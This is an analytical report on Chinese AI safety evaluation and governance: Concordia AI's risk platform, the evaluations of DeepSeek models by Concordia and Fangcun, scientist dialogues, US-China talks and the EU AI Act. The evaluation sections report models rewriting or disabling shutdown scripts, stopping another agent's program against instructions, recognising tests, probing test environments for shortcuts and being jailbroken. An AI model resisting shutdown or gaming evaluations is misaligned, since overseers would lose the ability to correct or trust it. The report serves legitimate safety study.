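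If an American foundation wanted to pay a Beijing group to test Kimi or Qwen, both sides would have to go through this process, and officials might ask why foreigners were paying for the test. Moonshot or Alibaba could pay for the same test by signing a contract, because the law does not cover ordinary contracts with Chinese companies. The law therefore gives Chinese evaluators a reason to live off fees from developers, the kind of income most likely to make outsiders doubt their results.

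### The risk monitoring platform

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, in late 2025. The first report, for the third quarter of that year, covered models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It assessed them for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

In each area, a model gets a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well it behaves. A cyber capability test might require the model to exploit a flaw in a program, and a safety test might check whether it refuses to help an attacker. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. If Northlake, the invented start-up, makes its next model much better at finding software flaws but leaves its refusals unchanged, the model's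 cyber index will rise even though its behaviour is no worse than before.

Concordia also picks out the models with the worst combinations of scores, which it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Imagine three models:

- A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety.
- B scores 70 for capability and 40 for safety.
- C scores 65 for capability and 70 for safety.

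A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe, so the most capable model is always on it. In the first report, most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models, which had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

Over the preceding year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures track the highest index recorded so far, so they can never fall, and one reckless release can raise them even if every other developer improves. Results for individual model families are more informative about the companies. The index stayed low throughout for GPT and Claude models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, it spiked early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while for Tencent's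 Hunyuan models it rose steeply for biological risks.

Many of the safeguards were poor. Only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused less than a fifth. Only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall but scored notably lower on biological risks. This comparison probably makes open-weight models look safer than they are, since Concordia tested them with their trained refusals intact.

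In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If safeguards against misuse were improving, much of that increase must have come from greater capability or from changes to the tests between the two versions. The severalfold increase is not directly comparable with the 17–50% in the first report.

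The platform names the companies, but it is hard to tell whether this has changed their behaviour. The most suggestive case is Tencent, which singled out biological safety and cybersecurity when it launched its latest model, Hy4, about a year after Concordia's warning about Hunyuan (Tencent, 2026, *Tencent Launches Hy4*). But many others, including the CAC, were concerned about biological risk by then, so Tencent may not have been responding to Concordia. A Tencent document that cited Concordia's scores, or reported rerunning its biology tests, would be much better evidence of Concordia's influence.

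### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The platform does not depend on a developer's cooperation, but DeepSeek cooperated on the assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of its flagship open-weight model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) sets out the terms. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, so the results could not affect the fee. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to review, change or veto the findings.

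Concordia had black-box access, meaning its testers sent requests to the model through an API and studied the answers without examining its internal workings. They tested it in the monitoring platform's four areas and a fifth, harmful manipulation, both with and without additional guardrails. They compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro, two Chinese rivals (Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

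The August model was much safer than the April one, and its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it did better than human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had extensive knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest model in that area. Compared with its predecessor, its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot, and it more often avoided persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models did.

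In loss-of-control tests, the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act in secret over long periods. But in tests without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases so that it would not be switched off, a result that made headlines. With guardrails on, it did so in 12%. In the set-up described in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), a script would shut the model down when it finished its task. In one run, the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

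The 40% figure applies only to scenarios that Concordia AI chose because they might provoke the behaviour, so it does not measure how often the model resists being switched off in ordinary use. The model also often recognised that it was being tested, so Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the shutdown results. According to Faisal, 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs contained signs of this recognition. If both percentages refer to the same runs, at least half of the runs in which the model disabled the script also contained such signs.

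A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would make 40% too low, or it might treat the script as part of a puzzle that the testers want it to solve, which would make 40% too high. Concordia treats the result as an early warning, which seems right. The test would be worth repeating within a realistic office task, where the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested.

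Safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so in at least one area they recovered less than half of the loss. With guardrails on and no attack, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

The testers also checked whether the model had seen test questions during training, which would inflate its scores. They read the logs for refusals on capability tests, since refusing can make a model look less capable than it is. In the logs, the model showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though it seldom found a real shortcut.

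Even the unguarded tests probably understate the risk from the downloadable model, because they were run without the outer filters but with the trained refusals still in place, which a determined misuser would strip out. V4 Pro's capability results are a better guide to what such a person could get from it. Concordia could have tested this directly, since anyone can download and alter the weights. Black-box tests, though suited to closed models, don't measure this risk, which is specific to open ones.

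### Fangcun AI's test without a commission

A month earlier, Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, had tested a newer DeepSeek model without being hired to. Fangcun describes itself as an independent safety organisation, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, calls Fangcun's report an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly assessing the safety controls of a domestic model. Fangcun said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or private access. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

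Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent, testing whether it would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The testing ran from 4 to 25 October through DeepSeek's public API. The model was released on 17 October, so Fangcun had at most nine days with it and presumably spent the earlier days on the older V4 models it used for comparison.

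The new model did better than those in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But it disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In another long task, it stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". They also warned that it often seemed to know it was in a test.

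| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Payment from DeepSeek | Yes, fixed in advance | None, according to Fangcun |
| Access | Black-box, through an API | Public API |
| Time from release to results | 15 weeks | Less than two weeks |
| Scope | Five areas of severe risk, and jailbreaks | Agent behaviour |
| Shutdown disabled | 40% without guardrails, 12% with them | 39% after a warning, 2% when told to allow shutdown |

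The 40% and 39% figures are close partly by coincidence, since the groups tested different models in different ways. Still, Concordia, which DeepSeek paid, reported a shutdown problem about as serious as the one found by an evaluator DeepSeek did not pay, which is evidence against the suspicion that Concordia went easy on its client. Fangcun's 2% result is more useful to engineers because it suggests that much of the behaviour comes from a model continuing an unfinished task, and that one clear instruction prevents most of it, at least in these tests. DeepSeek could add such an instruction to its own service immediately, but not to downloaded copies.

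### The case for independent evaluators

Chinese researchers have publicly tested Chinese models before, but the early tests mostly dealt with other dangers. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the models for China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, after the American security firm Robust Intelligence had found serious failings in them. A month later, in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), mainly from Beihang University and the security firm 360, used a set of questions in both Chinese and English. Both teams tested in Chinese, which many foreign testers do not do, but Ying and colleagues concentrated on unsafe content such as harmful text and images. Concordia and Fangcun have applied the same local knowledge to loss of control, and Concordia has also applied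 it to weapons risks.

Working with a domestic evaluator is also politically easier for a developer. If DeepSeek hired an American group, some people in China would ask why a national champion was showing its weaknesses to foreigners. Foreign groups have tested V4 Pro anyway. The American research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). Concordia reached much the same conclusion about deliberate attacks, and DeepSeek could not easily dismiss Concordia's finding as foreign hostility.

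Trust abroad is another attraction. Cheng Yuan, who co-wrote the assessment, argued that independence is the key to making people believe an evaluation's results. Concordia also has some standing outside China. The European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on what to require of external evaluators.

### Payment, timing and access

DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, which could bias the findings. Under the contract, DeepSeek could not cut the fee or edit the findings. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again, by DeepSeek or by another developer watching how this went, still has a reason to soften its wording or leave out a test likely to embarrass the client. Companies can also look for an evaluator they expect to be lenient. Western developers have the same problem. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute judged that external reviews across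 the industry were "far from independent".

Concordia's consulting business makes this harder. Auditors faced a similar conflict, and after Enron collapsed, the United States barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. There is no sign that Concordia advised DeepSeek on the safeguards it later tested. But if it ever tested safeguards it had advised a client on, it would be evaluating its own work, and a fixed fee would not remove that conflict. A simple remedy would be to state in each report what other services the evaluator had sold to the developer in the previous two years.

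Fangcun also has such conflicts. According to Stan, it helped Tencent test Hy4 before release in early November, days after publishing its findings on DeepSeek, one of Tencent's competitors. Nothing suggests that this affected the DeepSeek report, but readers should ask whether an evaluator depends on the rivals of the company it criticises, as well as on the company itself.

Timing is a more serious weakness of the V4 Pro assessment. Concordia published its results on 25 November, about fifteen weeks after the weights became available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) dates to 13 August. DeepSeek had planned to send every V4 Pro request on its own service to the cheaper V4.1 Flash from 14 September, as the small blog The AI Downside reported in *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). The assessment was therefore of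 most practical use to people running downloaded copies, who had no official guardrails.

Tencent has shown that testing before release is possible. It worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice. When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it planned to publish the weights and system cards (documents describing a model and its safety tests) over the following days. A bad result could therefore still have led Tencent to train the model further, delay publishing the weights or keep them private. It is not known whether either firm found anything that made Tencent change its plans, or whether either could have published a warning if Tencent had ignored its findings.

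The last objection is that Concordia may withhold criticism, because it needs developers' cooperation, seats on official committees and the government's tolerance, and could lose all three by being too harsh. Its record is more candid than this would suggest. It has called Chinese companies' safety disclosures generic and published poor results for named Chinese models. It has also given low risk scores to the American GPT and Claude families, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to please Beijing.

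However, Concordia AI does not say whether DeepSeek should have released this model's weights. In its summary, it calls for robust safeguards and continued testing of open-weight models. It also does not place the model in the green, yellow or red zone of the framework it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would have indicated what DeepSeek should do next. Concordia may have thought the evidence too weak for these judgements, especially given the model's awareness of the tests, but an organisation worried about losing its access would probably have left them out too.

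### Why DeepSeek hired an evaluator

DeepSeek changed its safety practice when it decided to pay for a critical test and give up control over the findings. Somebody with authority there must have agreed to this. V4 Pro became safer between April and August, before Concordia published the assessment, so the assessment cannot have caused the improvement. Concordia's earlier monitoring or private advice might have contributed, but so might FAR.AI's findings or DeepSeek's own research.

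Several things could also have led DeepSeek to commission the test. "Systemic risk", the term in the report's title, comes from European law, and DeepSeek published its own policy on such risks eight days after the report. This suggests that the company was preparing a wider set of safety documents, perhaps for foreign regulators or customers. In that case, DeepSeek already wanted an outside test, and Concordia let it get one in Beijing from people who already had tests for the relevant dangers.

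DeepSeek's next Pro model will be a better test of Concordia's influence. DeepSeek promised a V4.1 Pro but gave no date. If it lets Concordia test that model before releasing the weights, and fixes the shutdown problem in training instead of relying on guardrails, it will have acted on weaknesses that Concordia identified. Fangcun reported a similar shutdown problem first, so it would deserve part of the credit.

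## Scientist dialogues and talks between governments

Chinese and Western scientists had been discussing loss of control at private meetings for about three years when DeepSeek hired Concordia AI to test a model for that danger. These unofficial meetings are known as Track 2 talks. Talks between governments, known as Track 1, could do more to make companies act, but China and the United States held none on AI risks for two years after May 2024.

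### From a meeting to a developer

Nobody at a Track 2 meeting can give a company orders. For the meeting to have any effect, the scientists first have to agree that a risk is real. A Chinese participant then has to take that conclusion home to someone with more power over AI, such as an official, the head of a testing institute or a former student who works for a developer. That person has to act on it.

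Suppose a Beijing professor learns at a meeting that some models deliberately do badly on safety tests. She tells a colleague on a standards committee, who proposes a way to check for this, and two years later Northlake, the invented start-up, has to run the check. Over dinner, she also tells a former student who heads Northlake's training team, and he adds a similar check within a month. Only the committee's work is documented, so the public record will miss some of the fastest effects of these meetings. Professors could also exaggerate their influence, since nobody can check their accounts of private conversations.

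### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known Track 2 series on severe AI risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started it: Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua; Ya-Qin Zhang, also at Tsinghua and a former president of Baidu; Yoshua Bengio; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings.

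The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecoms agency ITU, lists 19 signatories to its statement. Most were academics or policy specialists, and none was an executive of a leading Chinese developer. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to require registration of the most capable models, including open-source copies. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach was safe before training or deploying a system. Russell said that companies unable to do this "cannot build or deploy their systems".

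Geoffrey Hinton joined the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as Silicon UK reported, and recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated to avoid nuclear war. They agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

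The red lines are clear as principles but hard to apply to a real model, and the signatories left the measurements to others. For example, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a limited ability to copy itself, and a developer could argue either way about whether that crosses the first line.

The signatories at the Beijing meeting included people with a direct say over models, such as Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, and Li Hang, then head of research at ByteDance. Two months later, Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, which required it to set its own limits on dangerous models. This is the most suggestive evidence that the dialogues influenced a developer's decision, but the organisers may have invited Zhang because Z.ai was already interested in international safety work. ByteDance did not sign in Seoul, although its head of research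 had signed in Beijing. Whatever influence the meeting had on Zhang, Z.ai has not published the framework it promised.

In September 2024 the group met in Venice, where former heads of state and other policy experts joined for the second half. The scientists asked developers to demonstrate to authorities in their own country that their systems would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out the proposal, including the idea that countries could limit market access to companies that met global standards. Oversight by domestic authorities suits Chinese politics better than international inspection would, because DeepSeek would answer to a Chinese regulator. However, the statement is mainly addressed to governments, according to the AGORA archive's summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024),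 so a company could reasonably wait for its government to ask for such a demonstration.

The fourth meeting was in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, Hinton, Yao and others discussed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They asked developers for evidence of safety before deployment and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. The timing was useful because the World AI Conference, where Hinton met Chinese officials, opened in Shanghai on 26 July.

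The most recent meeting, on AI-enabled attacks, took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories warned that, within a year, people with little technical skill and no state backing would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists their priorities, which include protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and getting better at evaluating them.

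The London agenda is narrower than the five prohibitions from Beijing, and the US and Chinese governments are more likely to act on it because they already fear attacks by criminals and terrorists. Even so, a Chinese developer that took the London declaration seriously would have to reconsider which models it releases, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

Contacts also continue between meetings. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Yao's College of AI at Tsinghua for a safety seminar. Some of the students there will probably work for Chinese developers, so such visits may matter as much as the declarations.

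### Policy dialogues and the International AI Safety Report

Other Track 2 talks bring together foreign policy specialists. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held talks on AI and national security since 2019 with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying leads. These talks have mostly dealt with military AI, such as whether a human should always control nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that a human should. The experts probably made that agreement easier to reach, but it applies to armed forces and didn't require AI developers to change anything.

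Fu's colleagues have since proposed ideas closer to developers' work. Just before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises her article. The two governments agreed on an incident channel four months later. Xiao may have helped, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for incident reporting in the same week as she did, and hotlines have been a standard arms control proposal since the Cold War.

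Some dialogues also include serving officials, and diplomats call these Track 1.5. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organisation, held their third in Beijing in August 2026, with about 40 people. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), the representatives called for cooperation on AI, trade, healthcare, food security and other subjects. Xinhua mentions officials, academics and business figures but no AI developer. A meeting with so many topics and so few engineers is more likely to improve relations in general than to change how anyone tests a model.

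Chinese scientists have also helped with the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio leads, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was on the expert advisory panel for the first full edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers for the 2026 edition. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that the aim was "to build a shared evidence base", because governments had disagreed about basic technical facts.

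The review makes no demands on companies, which may make it easier for Chinese institutions to use. In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it as evidence that AI was advancing fast and that its risks had become a global problem. The think tank then warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. This citation shows that the review has reached people who advise the Chinese government, but not that any developer has used it to choose a test. The review would still be a sensible starting point for an engineer looking for a test.

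### Shared wording and proven influence

Ya-Qin Zhang makes the boldest claim for the IDAIS meetings. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the research group FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, he says that many governments, including China's, have used the meetings' statements as a reference when making policy. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of the meetings, and he does not name a policy that drew on the statements.

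Similar wording in the statements and in Chinese documents might support him, but the dates complicate the comparison.

| Idea | In the dialogues | In a Chinese text | What the dates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Shanghai, July 2025 | Science ministry's ethical norms, 2021 | The Chinese text came first |
| AI safety is a global public good | Venice, September 2024 | Paper from several Chinese institutions, July 2024 | The Chinese text came first |
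| Red lines for catastrophic or existential risks | Beijing, March 2024 | CnAISDA's launch document, February 2025 | The dialogue came first, and some of the same people took part in both |
| AI might copy itself and seek power | Beijing, March 2024 | TC260's first framework, September 2024 | The dialogue came first, but there is no known link |
| Non-state actors might use AI to attack critical infrastructure | London, April 2026 | Commerce ministry's remarks on export controls, October 2026 | The dialogue came first, but the worry was already common |

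The first two rows suggest that ideas do not travel only from West to East. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that wrote the 2021 norms and led the drafting of the 2024 paper on public goods. He then signed the Venice statement, so he may have brought the phrase to Venice himself. When Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, he was repeating a Chinese formula that is older than the dialogues.

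CnAISDA's launch document is the best evidence that the dialogues had influence. It calls for scientific agreement on "risks and red lines" and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity. Yao, Xue and Zeng had signed similar statements at IDAIS meetings, and all three helped build the association. But they already advised the government or had its respect before the first meeting, and some of them had worried about AI for years. The dialogues probably gave them sharper language and foreign allies, but did not create the access that let them use either.

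The last row is weaker evidence of influence than it appears. Xiao wrote about non-state actors on 12 May 2026, the same week that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the term, and Tsinghua did not announce the London declaration until 27 May. All of them were probably reacting to the arrival of models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that are very good at hacking. The Chinese think tank that cited the safety report also named Mythos as an example.

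The dialogues do not seem to have brought the two sides to agree on open weights, the issue that matters most for Chinese developers. Bengio has warned that openly releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. When Fu announced CnAISDA in February 2025, she publicly disagreed with him, arguing that open models may be easier to misuse but that problems in them are also easier to find. Her argument has some merit for bugs and bias but is weaker for biological weapons, because finding a danger does not help much if the developer cannot recall the model.

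### Talks between governments

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They reached the agreement on nuclear weapons that November, and then contact on AI risks stopped.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the talks would aim to halt the "proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Taken literally, this would put open-weight releases at the centre of the agenda, but the Chinese announcement gave no details of it. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were.

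Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first reported exchange came after about eighteen, on 20 September in New York, during trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers it in one sentence at the end.

Later that week, Xi visited Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and the Chinese side said that a dialogue on AI would follow in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). However, the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026)).

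In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that Chinese negotiators had simply run out of time in September. It had spoken to people involved in the negotiations and in Track 2 talks. It suggested three subjects for November. The governments should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. They should also give China a full part in AI discussions and hear from more countries.

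Bessent's list overlapped with this. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

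It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither his remarks nor the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on the right course* (Xiong, 2026), mentions a separate session on AI. On 24 November, the magazine Caixin still said the next dialogue was set for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as enough.

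The incident channel could influence developers' safety practice even though it is an agreement between states. Suppose an agent running on a Chinese company's servers escapes from a test and breaks into an American hospital's network. Beijing can warn Washington only if the company has noticed and told Chinese officials, so a working channel would give Beijing a reason to make developers monitor their agents and report incidents within hours. The channel would work less well for downloaded copies of open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor.

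The two countries' agreements on AI so far have covered nuclear weapons, military decisions and incidents, and none would have stopped or delayed the release of a Chinese model. A rule on testing before release would affect developers more directly. In Caixin, legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### American and Chinese doubts

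Many American policymakers are wary of helping a rival. Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe concern that technical cooperation could accidentally improve Chinese capabilities with military uses, and proposals in Congress to restrict joint AI research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to it. Someone who runs a test for biological knowledge does learn something about which knowledge is dangerous. But many safety methods are already public, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had used Britain's testing software without a treaty. By November 2026, the Trump administration was offering to exchange testing practices, so it had apparently decided that some of this risk was worth taking.

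Critics also worry that talks will replace action. China gains standing simply by attending, which seems to be largely why its government backed CnAISDA. US conduct also gives sceptics reason for doubt. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Chinese developers would have little reason to expect a binding agreement soon.

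Many on the Chinese side suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. This suspicion was clear in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown and China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. Amodei's critics could ask why one of the leading companies wants everyone to slow down. American policy makes the suspicion more plausible. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The day after the leaders' meeting, Bessent said that American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

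Whether a slowdown would protect the American lead depends on its design. If every company had to stop on the same date, the gap would stay the same. If companies instead had to stop at a certain level of capability, American labs would reach it first and have to wait, and Chinese labs could catch up. A Chinese government that trusted the inspections might even prefer a capability limit. Without that trust, it would have to worry that American companies were secretly continuing with far more computing power.

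Chinese experts have said what kind of talks they would accept. Cai wants exchanges to be reciprocal and limited to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She warned that China would not accept a passive role under rules written by the United States alone, or let safety become an excuse to restrict open-source models. This last condition would be hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim of stopping powerful models from spreading.

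The foreign ministry's spokesman said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the government dialogue on AI with the United States, Xinhua reported, so the ministry has not rejected talks themselves. Chinese scientists have also signed statements at least as demanding as Amodei's proposal. At Ditchley, Yao and Zhang backed a plan they had helped write, under which governments would shut down any AI system that crossed certain red lines, along with all its copies. Unlike Amodei's proposal, the plan did not come from an American company that competes with Chinese ones.

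## Foreign law, stock market disclosure and scientific journals

The European Union already has a rule that applies to companies outside Europe and would delay the release of a Chinese model. The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on any such rule. Stock exchanges control access to money and scientific journals control access to prestige, so both can ask a developer for safety information in return, though neither has authority over models.

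### Which Chinese models fall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once a company puts it on the European market, wherever the company is based. Free downloads, chatbots and paid APIs all count. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company can't assume a model it keeps in-house is outside the law.

A company that publishes its model's weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. But it loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk, the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models.

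By default, a model counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). By that rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A model with 60 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would just exceed it.

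A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to whether it crosses the threshold. Zhang Ying (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article for Internet Law Review, sets the line for frontier Chinese models at 70 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total and still seems to fall below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. Otherwise it relies largely on companies to notify it. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) criticises the fact that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them. Such checks matter especially for Chinese developers that don't publish how much computing power they used.

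### What the Code of Practice would require

The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it as a misuser might. The provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Code is voluntary and creates no new legal obligations. A company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

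The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Commission also mentioned threats to fundamental rights when it announced the start of enforcement, according to ChinaTechNews's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026).

Signatories of the Code write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, a requirement that CAICT left out of the Chinese industry pledge.

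A signatory must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process or the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, it must give some outside evaluators free access to the model. Under the Code, an assessment done as late as Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro could have helped with monitoring, but it could not have replaced an outside test before launch.

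The hardest requirement for Chinese developers is probably that safeguards must withstand attacks, including retraining, given how the model is released. A company would find it difficult to defend a refusal as a safeguard if users can easily remove it from downloaded weights. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the company publishes them.

The Code's list of risks may already have influenced a test in Beijing. For its "systemic risk assessment" of DeepSeek's model, Concordia added harmful manipulation to its usual four risk areas, which brought its list close to the Code's. However, Concordia's earlier framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory also covered manipulation, so Concordia could have added this area without drawing on the Code.

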